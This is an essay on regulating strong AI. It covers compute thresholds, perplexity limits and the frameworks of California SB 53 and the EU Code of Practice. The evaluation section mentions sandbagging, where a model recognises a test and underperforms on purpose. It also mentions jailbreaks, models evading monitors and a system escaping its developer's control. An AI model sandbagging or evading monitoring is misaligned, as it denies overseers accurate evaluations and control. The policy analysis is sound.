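# Whether lawmakers can write effective regulation for strong artificial intelligence, and whether such laws would be obeyed

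## The question and where it comes from

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, whether or not it is conscious. It includes what many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), as well as superintelligence, which is far beyond human ability. *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010), an early legal essay on the subject, described such machines as having "the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving". Existing laws deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies that develop these models are the most likely to build strong AI.

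Sceptics doubt that legislators can write rules that fit strong AI, because experts struggle to define it and it changes from month to month. They also expect developers and states to evade any rules, because so much money and military power is at stake. McGinnis held both views. He thought that government lacked the knowledge to set clear requirements for safe AI, and that any prohibition was certain to fail.

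### What would count as an effective law

Doubt about whether lawmakers can write effective regulation is separate from doubt about whether it would be obeyed, and either can be right while the other is wrong. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 plainly banned a class of weapons. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) recounts how the Soviet Union and several other signatories secretly expanded their weapons programmes after signing it. A sharper definition of a biological weapon would not have stopped them. The American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 had the opposite problem. Congress wrote it to control home taping, but *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Heavier penalties would not have helped, because makers of recording machines could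 obey every clause while listeners copied music on their computers.

To be effective, a law must cover the conduct that creates the danger and require something that reduces the danger, and those it binds must mostly comply. Doubts about drafting concern the first two conditions, and doubts about obedience concern the third. For example, a statute might cover every frontier developer and get full compliance, yet be ineffective because it only requires them to file a report that changes nothing about how they train or release models.

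How much compliance a law needs depends on the danger it addresses. For many harms, partial compliance is well worth having. If nine factories in ten cut their emissions, for example, the air gets cleaner. Strong AI may be different. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) warned in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with the danger, that a single nation's refusal to cooperate might lead to catastrophe, and that making only some systems safe would not be enough. A duty to report accidents is useful even if some developers neglect it, but a ban on building a system that could do worldwide damage is worth much less if one capable developer ignores it.

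Although the doubts are separate, problems with drafting can cause problems with compliance, and vice versa. McGinnis considered a proposal that scientists swear an oath not to do research leading to AI that could displace humanity. Even scientists who wanted to keep the oath would find it hard, he argued, because nobody can predict which discoveries will advance the field. Sotala and Yampolskiy described the reverse case, in which developers regard the rules as a nuisance and the fears behind them as overblown, and so follow only the letter of the law. They concluded that persuading governments might not be enough, and that the much larger group of people working in the field might also need persuading.

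### The early debate

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in 2000 that humanity should give up research into the most dangerous uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He called this "relinquishment". Much of the early writing on regulating strong AI is a reply to him.

Hughes shared Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. He argued that states would not abandon technologies that promised cures and cleaner industry, and that they needed the research to defend themselves against anyone who cheated. He proposed to deal with AI much as governments had dealt with toxic chemicals and dangerous cars, by investigating, educating the public, pressing for laws and agencies to enforce them, funding safer designs, and keeping up the pressure so that industry did not capture the agencies. Unlike that earlier regulation, regulation of AI had to be global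 and had to come before the first disaster. Hughes wanted transnational agencies that could inspect and verify, backed by sanctions and, in the last resort, military force. He conceded that this plan, which goes far beyond ordinary car safety regulation, might sound as quixotic as Joy's. He also saw a problem peculiar to AI. Inspectors would have no obvious facility to visit, so surveillance would have to extend across the world's information networks.

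Other writers concentrated on who should decide what is too dangerous. In a 2004 book on catastrophes, the American judge Richard Posner suggested a federal board that would review research projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. In its chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he complained that the law was doing little to control such risks, and that the task could not be left to scientists. Wilson's 2013 paper *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* proposed a binding treaty on AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology. The treaty would rest on the precautionary principle, which allows governments to restrict an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. If a body of experts agreed that a line of research gave a "reasonable level of concern", states would have to regulate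 the research or even suspend it.

Both schemes offer a response to the doubt that lawmakers can write effective rules. The legislature need not describe the dangerous research in advance, because experts will recognise it when they see it. The schemes do less to address the doubt that the rules would be obeyed, since a board can review only the projects it knows about and a treaty binds only the states that join.

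McGinnis had attacked this weakness in 2010. He argued that AI brings military advantage, so if the United States gave it up, hostile states would have more reason to pursue it. A treaty would face the same obstacles that have defeated nuclear disarmament, and they would be worse because a bomb needs heavy infrastructure, while AI research "can be done in a garage". Inspectors would also have to watch all the different routes that might lead to strong AI. He doubted that a government could easily enforce a ban even on its own residents, because the research could earn them so much money. He preferred that the United States fund "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not turn on people, with panels of computer and cognitive scientists awarding the grants, as similar panels do for medical research.

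McGinnis's garage example is out of date, because developers now train frontier models on very large stocks of specialised chips that few companies can afford. Winter and Bullock estimate that a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have applied to about five firms. The leading developers are therefore much easier to find than McGinnis supposed, although the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling and the number of capable developers may grow. His point about knowledge is also weaker than it looks. If panels of scientists can judge which grant applications include adequate safeguards, a regulator could consult the same people, though a company under investigation may be less open with them than a grant applicant would be. The argument from rivalry between states holds up better, since it does not depend on how cheap the research is.

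A related worry is that compliance takes time. *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short wiki history of the debate by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, cites a 2015 argument by Kaushal and Nolan that regulation would give a speed advantage to any project willing to skirt it. On this view, a strict law fails to stop careless developers and also helps them win.

Sotala and Yampolskiy set out most of these objections and added some of their own. Legislation tends to lag behind technology, and interest groups lobby over its content. They also reported a suggestion by Goertzel and Pitt that governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", a feat that made strong AI look imminent to everyone, when there might be too little time left to negotiate a treaty. They still cautiously favored regulation, because governments had brought many technologies under international rules, an arms race seemed to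 them one of the worst possible outcomes, and cutting-edge research usually requires large investments that outsiders might detect. They admitted that they did not know which form of regulation would work best, and they thought any regulation of AGI was unlikely in the near future because mainstream academics did not then take the threat seriously.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Scherer (2016) turned the discussion towards institutions. He wrote when American law had almost nothing on AI beyond a few state rules for driverless cars and drones, and he explained why rules made in advance would be difficult. AI research needs little visible infrastructure. Its contributors may live in many countries, its components may come from people who never coordinated, and outsiders may be unable to see a harmful feature in the finished system. Relying on lawsuits after harm occurs is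 also a problem, because an autonomous system may do things its makers did not foresee and cannot stop, and a lawsuit is an inadequate response to a catastrophe. Experts also had no agreed definition of AI that a statute could use.

Scherer nonetheless thought that effective regulation should be possible, partly because large corporations were doing more and more of the work on AI. He assigned tasks by competence: legislatures would set the principles, a specialised agency would fill in the content, and courts would assign responsibility after an injury. The agency would certify AI systems as safe. Makers and operators of certified systems would face limited liability for harm, while those of uncertified systems would face strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault. Certification would be voluntary. This eases the doubt about whether developers would obey, because one who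 declined certification would break no law and would only bear more of the risk. However, the incentive weakens when damages exceed what the developer can pay, and the damage from the worst accidents that people fear from strong AI would exceed any company's assets.

### Four present answers

Some writers would have governments rely on enforcing existing statutes and encouraging voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock associate this position with the libertarian writer Adam Thierer and his phrase "permissionless innovation". Robohub's *Problems with precautionary principle-minded tech regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014) treats innovators as "innocent until proven guilty" unless a thorough benefit-cost analysis shows a clear need for immediate restraint.

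Others favour light laws that require developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. Legislators would learn from this evidence before attempting anything stricter. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

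Winter and Bullock want governments to build capacity now so that stronger action remains possible later. They would avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on expert staff, model testing, secure information channels and flexible legal powers. They argue that such institutions take years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably act too late.

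The remaining answer is to impose strict limits, either through licences that let companies develop only systems already proven safe, or through a treaty that prohibits frontier development. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, finds that existing initiatives address issues such as consumer safety and privacy but not the threat to human survival. Winter and Bullock oppose a treaty ban on the merits and also think it has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

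People who would rely on existing law largely accept the doubt about whether lawmakers can write effective rules for strong AI. Those who favor light laws and capacity-building think time and information can resolve that doubt, and they accept the risk that something irreversible happens in the meantime. Advocates of strict limits reject that risk, but their proposals raise the most serious doubts about obedience, because a developer has much more reason to evade a ban than a duty to publish a document.

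### The main laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department, but the government dropped it after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. State legislatures have acted instead. According to Winter and Bullock, the laws of California and New York essentially require the kind of safety document that leading companies were already publishing voluntarily. The European Union's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, goes further by calling for a separate report on each model.

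By December 2026 only the European and Californian laws had begun to apply. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026), and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois statute as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The European, Californian and New York laws all identify the most powerful models partly by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

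| Law | Whom it covers | Main duty | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | Providers of general-purpose models, with added duties for those posing systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Document the model; for systemic-risk models, also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025; enforcement by the European Commission from 2 August 2026 |
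| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with added duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework (larger developers) and report critical safety incidents | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents | 1 January 2027 |
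| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to those in California and New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

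## Defining what the law covers

The European, Californian and New York laws all use training computation as a measure, although it is not the same thing as intelligence or danger. Legislators use it because nobody has given them a definition of intelligence that a court could easily apply.

### Scherer's argument and Danaher's reply

The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, set out Scherer's doubt about defining AI as an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

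1. If lawmakers cannot adequately define what they are regulating, they will find it difficult to build an effective regulatory system.
2. Lawmakers cannot adequately define artificial intelligence.
3. Lawmakers will therefore find it difficult to build an effective regulatory system for AI.

Scherer argued most fully for the premise that AI is hard to define, because "intelligence" is hard to define. Humans are the only beings that everyone agrees are intelligent, so definitions rely on human traits such as self-awareness and the use of language, which are themselves hard to define. The definitions also change. Scherer quoted a complaint by John McCarthy, the computer scientist usually credited with the term "artificial intelligence", that "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Playing chess, for example, once counted as a sign of intelligence, but when a computer beat the world's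 best player in 1997, observers decided that chess was not a good test.

Scherer looked for candidate definitions in the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which sorts eight definitions into four groups: thinking like a human, acting like a human, thinking rationally and acting rationally.

A definition based on thinking like a human covers too little. Chess computers beat every human player without reasoning about the game as people do, and Danaher pointed out that a law built on human-like thought would miss many such systems, including some that could pose the largest risks. A definition based on acting like a human, which goes back to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, misses these systems too. It also covers too much, since a harmless chatbot may fool people for a few minutes.

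Thinking rationally usually means having goals and reasoning towards them. In ordinary speech a goal is an intention, and Scherer thought that whether a machine can have intentions was a question for metaphysics more than for law. Lawmakers could leave intention out and call a goal any end that someone can state precisely, but then even a simple stamping machine has a goal, which is to stamp. Acting rationally means doing whatever should bring the best result. That description fits chess programs and the computer opponents in video games, which threaten nobody, and it leaves out systems that behave irrationally, which may be more dangerous because they are harder to predict. Scherer settled for a definition that he admitted was circular. For his purposes, AI meant machines that can do tasks that would require intelligence if a human did them.

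Danaher accepted most of this but questioned the other premise, which depends on the word "adequately". Governments regulate "energy", "medicine" and "transport", though all of these terms are vague to some degree. He thought lawmakers could write a definition that covers most of the cases that matter, well enough to deal with the risks, and they probably shouldn't look for one that sorts every possible case correctly. He advised legislators to put a vague and over-inclusive definition in the founding statute and let regulators work out which systems deserve their attention.

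The comparison with medicine only partly supports Danaher. American law defines a drug largely by its intended use, which the seller normally declares on the label, and officials then judge one product at a time. But a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Vagueness also does more harm as penalties rise. A company unsure whether it has to publish a safety document can publish one anyway and lose little, but it has much more reason to complain if it can't tell whether its next training run is a crime. American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. Danaher's reply is therefore a strong defence of the light laws now in force but a weaker defence of a ban.

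### How California narrowed its definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) begins with a definition about as broad as Danaher recommended. It defines an AI model as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence its surroundings, "for explicit or implicit objectives". Because the objectives can be implicit, a court doesn't have to decide whether the machine has intentions. The requirement to infer probably excludes the stamping machine, but chess programs and spam filters still qualify.

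The statute then narrows the category to foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data, designed for general purposes, and adaptable to many different tasks. This excludes the chess program. Frontier models are the foundation models above the 10²⁶ threshold, and the revenue test further limits which developers have the heaviest duties.

Bargaining shaped these thresholds as much as analysis did. According to a California Assembly committee report (2025), to meet opponents' concerns the bill's supporters raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. California thus kept Danaher's broad opening definition without the discretion that was supposed to go with it.

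### Training computation

A rough estimate of training computation needs only two numbers:

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

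Training a one-trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold. Training a model a tenth the size on the same data takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold but above the EU's 10²⁵.

The developer of the trillion-parameter model could stay below California's threshold by training on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20, for a total of 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. But California also counts fine-tuning (further training on more specialised data) and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Another 5 × 10²⁴ operations of either would put the model over the threshold.

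Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these models N should include only those. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters, used 37 billion on each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and in January 2025 R1 matched one of OpenAI's best public systems on many tests.

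A developer can check its own total training compute from its records of chips and running time. Outsiders mostly have to guess, because the leading companies keep the numbers secret, and their guesses have been poor. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He said outsiders had generally assumed more, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, the figure also includes training after the initial run. A reply there noted that Anthropic's very strongest models could be among the exceptions. Even so, most of the models that Anthropic, a leading developer, released in 2026 fall outside California's definition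 of a frontier model.

McCandlish credited much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that requires 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would require 4 × 10²⁵ next year and about 4.4 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is below the European threshold as well. An equally capable model would then fall below a threshold that had not changed.

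Computation after the initial training run weakens the measure in another way. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way. California counts the extra computation that goes into reinforcement learning, but not the computation used each time someone runs the model. A customer can therefore pay for longer reasoning and get more ability from a model without changing its legal status.

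A small model can also learn from a large one's outputs, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and programming. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, tens of thousands of times less than California's threshold. SB 53 counts the computation used for a model's original training run and later modifications, but its text does not mention the computation used to train another model whose outputs serve as training data. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning a covered model. The California Assembly analysis puts that threshold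 at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is also far too high to cover distillation on this scale.

Despite its flaws, the computation threshold is useful, mainly because it can apply before a model is trained. A developer plans its computation before training starts, so SB 53 can cover a company that only "intends" to use enough to cross the threshold, whereas nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The threshold also spares small companies the expense of finding out whether the law applies to them, which was one of the legislature's stated aims. It only has to help officials decide where to look first, so it does not have to separate dangerous models from safe ones.

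The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but the provider may contest that presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its test results or its number of users. California's threshold is fixed and allows neither kind of exception.

A first filter still has to catch most of what matters, and on McCandlish's figures California's threshold no longer does. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish added that policy should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believed it trains more efficiently. A company's proposal to increase its own burden deserves consideration, even if it also promotes the company. But if the compute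 needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, that would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in about two years.

### Revenue, tested capability and type of use

Revenue indicates how much regulation a company can afford. It has little to do with danger, but it is easy to check because companies already keep accounts for tax authorities and investors. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue together, so a firm cannot avoid the threshold by splitting into subsidiaries. But a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing could train a model far above 10²⁶ FLOP without having to publish a safety framework, although it would have to report critical safety incidents like any other frontier developer. The California Legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need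 another law.

SB 1047 had used training cost as well as computation to define the models it covered. They had to cost more than $100 million to train at average market prices for cloud computing, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", which left the initial check to the developer. Such a test also loosens as computing prices fall, because the same training run costs less.

Testing what a model can do comes much closer to measuring the danger. Independent evaluators can run the tests if the developer gives them access, and the results reflect gains from better algorithms, reinforcement learning and distillation. But developers can prepare their models for the tests. Epoch AI warns that its index overestimates some models because developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and it finds some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

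Companies now want high scores because they attract customers, but if the law imposed an audit or a ban above a certain score, a developer would want its model to score just well enough to sell. Evaluators would then have to look for scores that understate a model's ability as well as scores that overstate it. Individual tests also stop being informative once most models pass them. An index that combines several tests stays informative for longer, but its scale depends on its designers' modelling choices, much as an IQ scale does. A legislature that chose a cut-off of 150 therefore could not say that a model scoring 150 was twice as dangerous as one scoring 75.

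Lawmakers can instead regulate by type of use. The EU AI Act sets special requirements for AI systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. This approach suits harms that occur when an organisation applies AI to people's lives, and a regulator can often see the product on sale. Sellers can evade such rules by describing a product as general-purpose and forbidding the regulated use in their terms of service, even if their customers ignore those terms. A more serious problem for regulating strong AI this way is that a system could escape its developer's control before anyone had sold it for any use.

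### Definitions of strong AI itself

A law that prohibited or licensed strong AI would seem to need a definition of it. "AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks" is clear enough for conversation, but in court a developer with billions at stake would ask which tasks, which people and how many tasks count as "most". The developer could also easily find a task that its system does badly.

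The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, combines several traits in an attempt at a better definition. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, can match or exceed human performance across most domains, and might modify itself in ways that could circumvent human control. Each trait is open to the same dispute, and the words "potentially" and "plausibly" in the text leave more room for it. The bill's testing programme avoids the problem by covering systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

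A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence, follows the same pattern. It defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition makes the drafters' fear clear, but no inspector could safely confirm that a system meets it. In practice, the treaty again relies on a numerical limit, banning training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Under that limit, the smaller model in the example above, with 100 billion parameters, could train on only about 1.7 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. The drafters accept that they would forbid many harmless models to stay well clear of a dangerous one.

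Lawmakers could also define the offence by what researchers are trying to build. Courts routinely judge intent, for example when deciding whether a killing is murder or something less. A ban on research aimed at strong AI would need no technical threshold, and it might discourage scientists who want to obey the law. It would be less effective against a company that says, and may believe, that it is building a very good assistant for scientists.

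The word "superintelligence" has become less useful in the United States. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" without changing AI's legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The administration's term now includes even spam filters. The order does not change what existing statutes cover, but a Congress that wanted to restrict systems far beyond human ability would have to spell out what it meant.

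### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed replacing verbal definitions with a measurement. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that modern AI gets its abilities mainly from a single process, training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should therefore track how well their models predict.

Before each token in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, then averages these values over the whole text. This average is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and the perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 and a log-perplexity of about 1.39. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1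 and a log-perplexity of 0, so lower scores are better.

Pachocki wanted developers to commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", which they would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some concrete milestone. He expected transformative new abilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but said he did not know what they would be, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up, as *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports.

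Perplexity has a clear advantage over training computation because it reflects improvements in algorithms. If a developer finds a better algorithm and trains a stronger model with fewer operations, the FLOP count falls even though the model has improved. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who preferred perplexity to computation for this reason.

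Comparing companies is awkward but probably manageable. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this would not be hard. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) likewise thought that an outside body could fairly easily make a shared dataset for testing every company's models.

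The more damaging objection is that developers measure loss after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply of 4 December, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. He used OpenAI's models to show how much it can miss. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

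| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have similar losses, meaning they predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A limit on loss anywhere between 0.876 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz noticed the same pattern in OpenAI's published curve, which shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Kaplan concluded that loss indicates a model's minimum capability but not its maximum.

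A limit on pretraining would also give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which the limit would not measure. Summarising the reply, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own.

Developers could also game a limit on perplexity. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives any token containing that letter a probability of zero, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. The law would treat it as the least capable model in the world, even though it could still write excellent software. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler versions would be harder to catch. It would also be unclear whether some companies were gaming the limit at all, such as one that starts training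 its models to predict several tokens at a time instead of optimising for the next one.

Perplexity can mislead even when nobody is cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves this for compact models that use the transformer, the design behind most language models. If such a model predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another that it gets wrong while its perplexity stays very low. The proof doesn't show that these sequences are common, so it matters less to a regulator than the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

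Larsen and colleagues still favoured a limit, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance. They expected that the most blatant gaming would be discovered and that the parties could then amend the standard, and they thought even an incomplete limit would slow development. They worried more that companies would keep finding better training methods and hold them in reserve, so that AI abilities would jump if someone stole the methods or a company broke the agreement.

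Kaplan would use several measures at once: a capability score taken after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results, including those for models never released to the public. Developers could again prepare for the capability test, but a company hiding a dangerous model would have to fool the auditors on every measure at once.

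## Deciding what developers must do

Once a legislature has settled which developers to cover, it must decide what to require of them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) offers aircraft certification as one model for AI. The American aviation agency approves a design and all its parts before a company may build copies. But engineers can test a wing by bending it until it breaks, while no agreed test shows that a strong AI system is safe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, acknowledged a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation".

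A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a model that doesn't do it in the test may still be able to. A model that can't plan a cyberattack when a tester just asks may manage it with better tools, more computing time or a little extra training. Testers call drawing out such abilities "elicitation", and they rarely know when they have done enough of it. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and perform badly on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging".

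### Four ways to write the duty

Suppose a legislature wants developers to test, before release, whether each new model would help someone make a biological weapon. It could write the duty in four ways. The wording in the table is illustrative.

| Form of duty | What the law might require | What legislators must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Precise rule | Attempts to get weapons advice from the model must succeed less than 1% of the time | Which test to use and which score is safe |
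| Standard of care | Take reasonable care in testing the model | Only the general aim, since a court judges the details later |
| Required result | Release the model only if its yearly chance of contributing to 50 deaths is below one in a million | How much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it |
| Developer's own plan | Publish a testing plan and follow it | Which topics the plan must cover |

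Precise rules are the easiest to enforce, because everyone can see what counts as a breach, but they are also the easiest to get wrong. For example, a law could require that fewer than 1% of attempted jailbreaks succeed, where a jailbreak is a prompt meant to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. If attempts are independent, 299 failures in a row would give a tester 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. But a model with a rate of 0.9% would satisfy the rule, and an attacker who tried 300 times would still have about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. Legislators would also have to specify the kinds of attack, and developers could then train their models to resist only those.

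Under a standard of care, legislators need to know much less. A judge or jury decides later whether the testing was reasonable, using what experts have learned by then. But that decision usually comes after someone has been hurt. Courts also often start from what careful firms in the industry do, and developers of frontier models have few settled practices to compare. California chose not to impose this duty in SB 53, although the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledge that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

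A law can require a result and let developers find the cheapest way to achieve it. This works well when an inspector can measure the result, as with smoke from a chimney, but nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe from a new kind of system. The legislature could instead wait and punish any developer whose model causes a catastrophe, but for the worst accidents that would be too late.

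The remaining option is the developer's own plan, written by the people who know most about the model. They can revise it as testing improves, without waiting for a new statute. But they can also promise very little, or word the plan so loosely that no conduct would violate it. And a developer can rewrite a promise it finds inconvenient.

### Plans in California and Europe

SB 53 relies mainly on this last form. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it identifies and responds to dangerous capabilities and how it uses outside assessors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. When it releases a model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the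 extent to which outsiders took part, though it could apparently comply with the last requirement by stating that none did.

Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks gives the law some force, since a breach can cost up to $1 million. It also gives their lawyers a reason to keep the frameworks vague. For example, a company that promised to withhold any model with a jailbreak rate above 1% would risk a fine if it released one at 1.2%. A rival that promised to "conduct appropriate testing and consider the results" could release the same model with little risk of a fine.

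Developers may also change their frameworks. They must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the act sets no waiting period before the change takes effect. A developer whose new model crossed a threshold in its framework might therefore try to amend the threshold, release the model, and publish the change and justification afterwards. A court could find that this violates the requirement to comply with a published framework, but the act doesn't settle the question.

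The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also calls for each developer to write its own framework, but specifies the contents in much more detail. Signing is voluntary. The Commission offers signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way, but following the Code does not conclusively prove that they have obeyed the AI Act.

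For the weapons example, a signatory would go through roughly these steps:

1. It defines measurable tiers of capability for biological risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.
2. It tests the model with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art".
3. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, though a word such as "moderate" will do.
4. It compares the estimate with its own criteria for acceptable risk, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail.
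5. It proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, or add safeguards and start again.
6. It sends the EU's AI Office a report justifying the decision, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

The Code addresses elicitation by requiring testers to match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, for example by giving it tools or fine-tuning it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes this requirement. A test that omits these steps doesn't meet it if criminals could plausibly take them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

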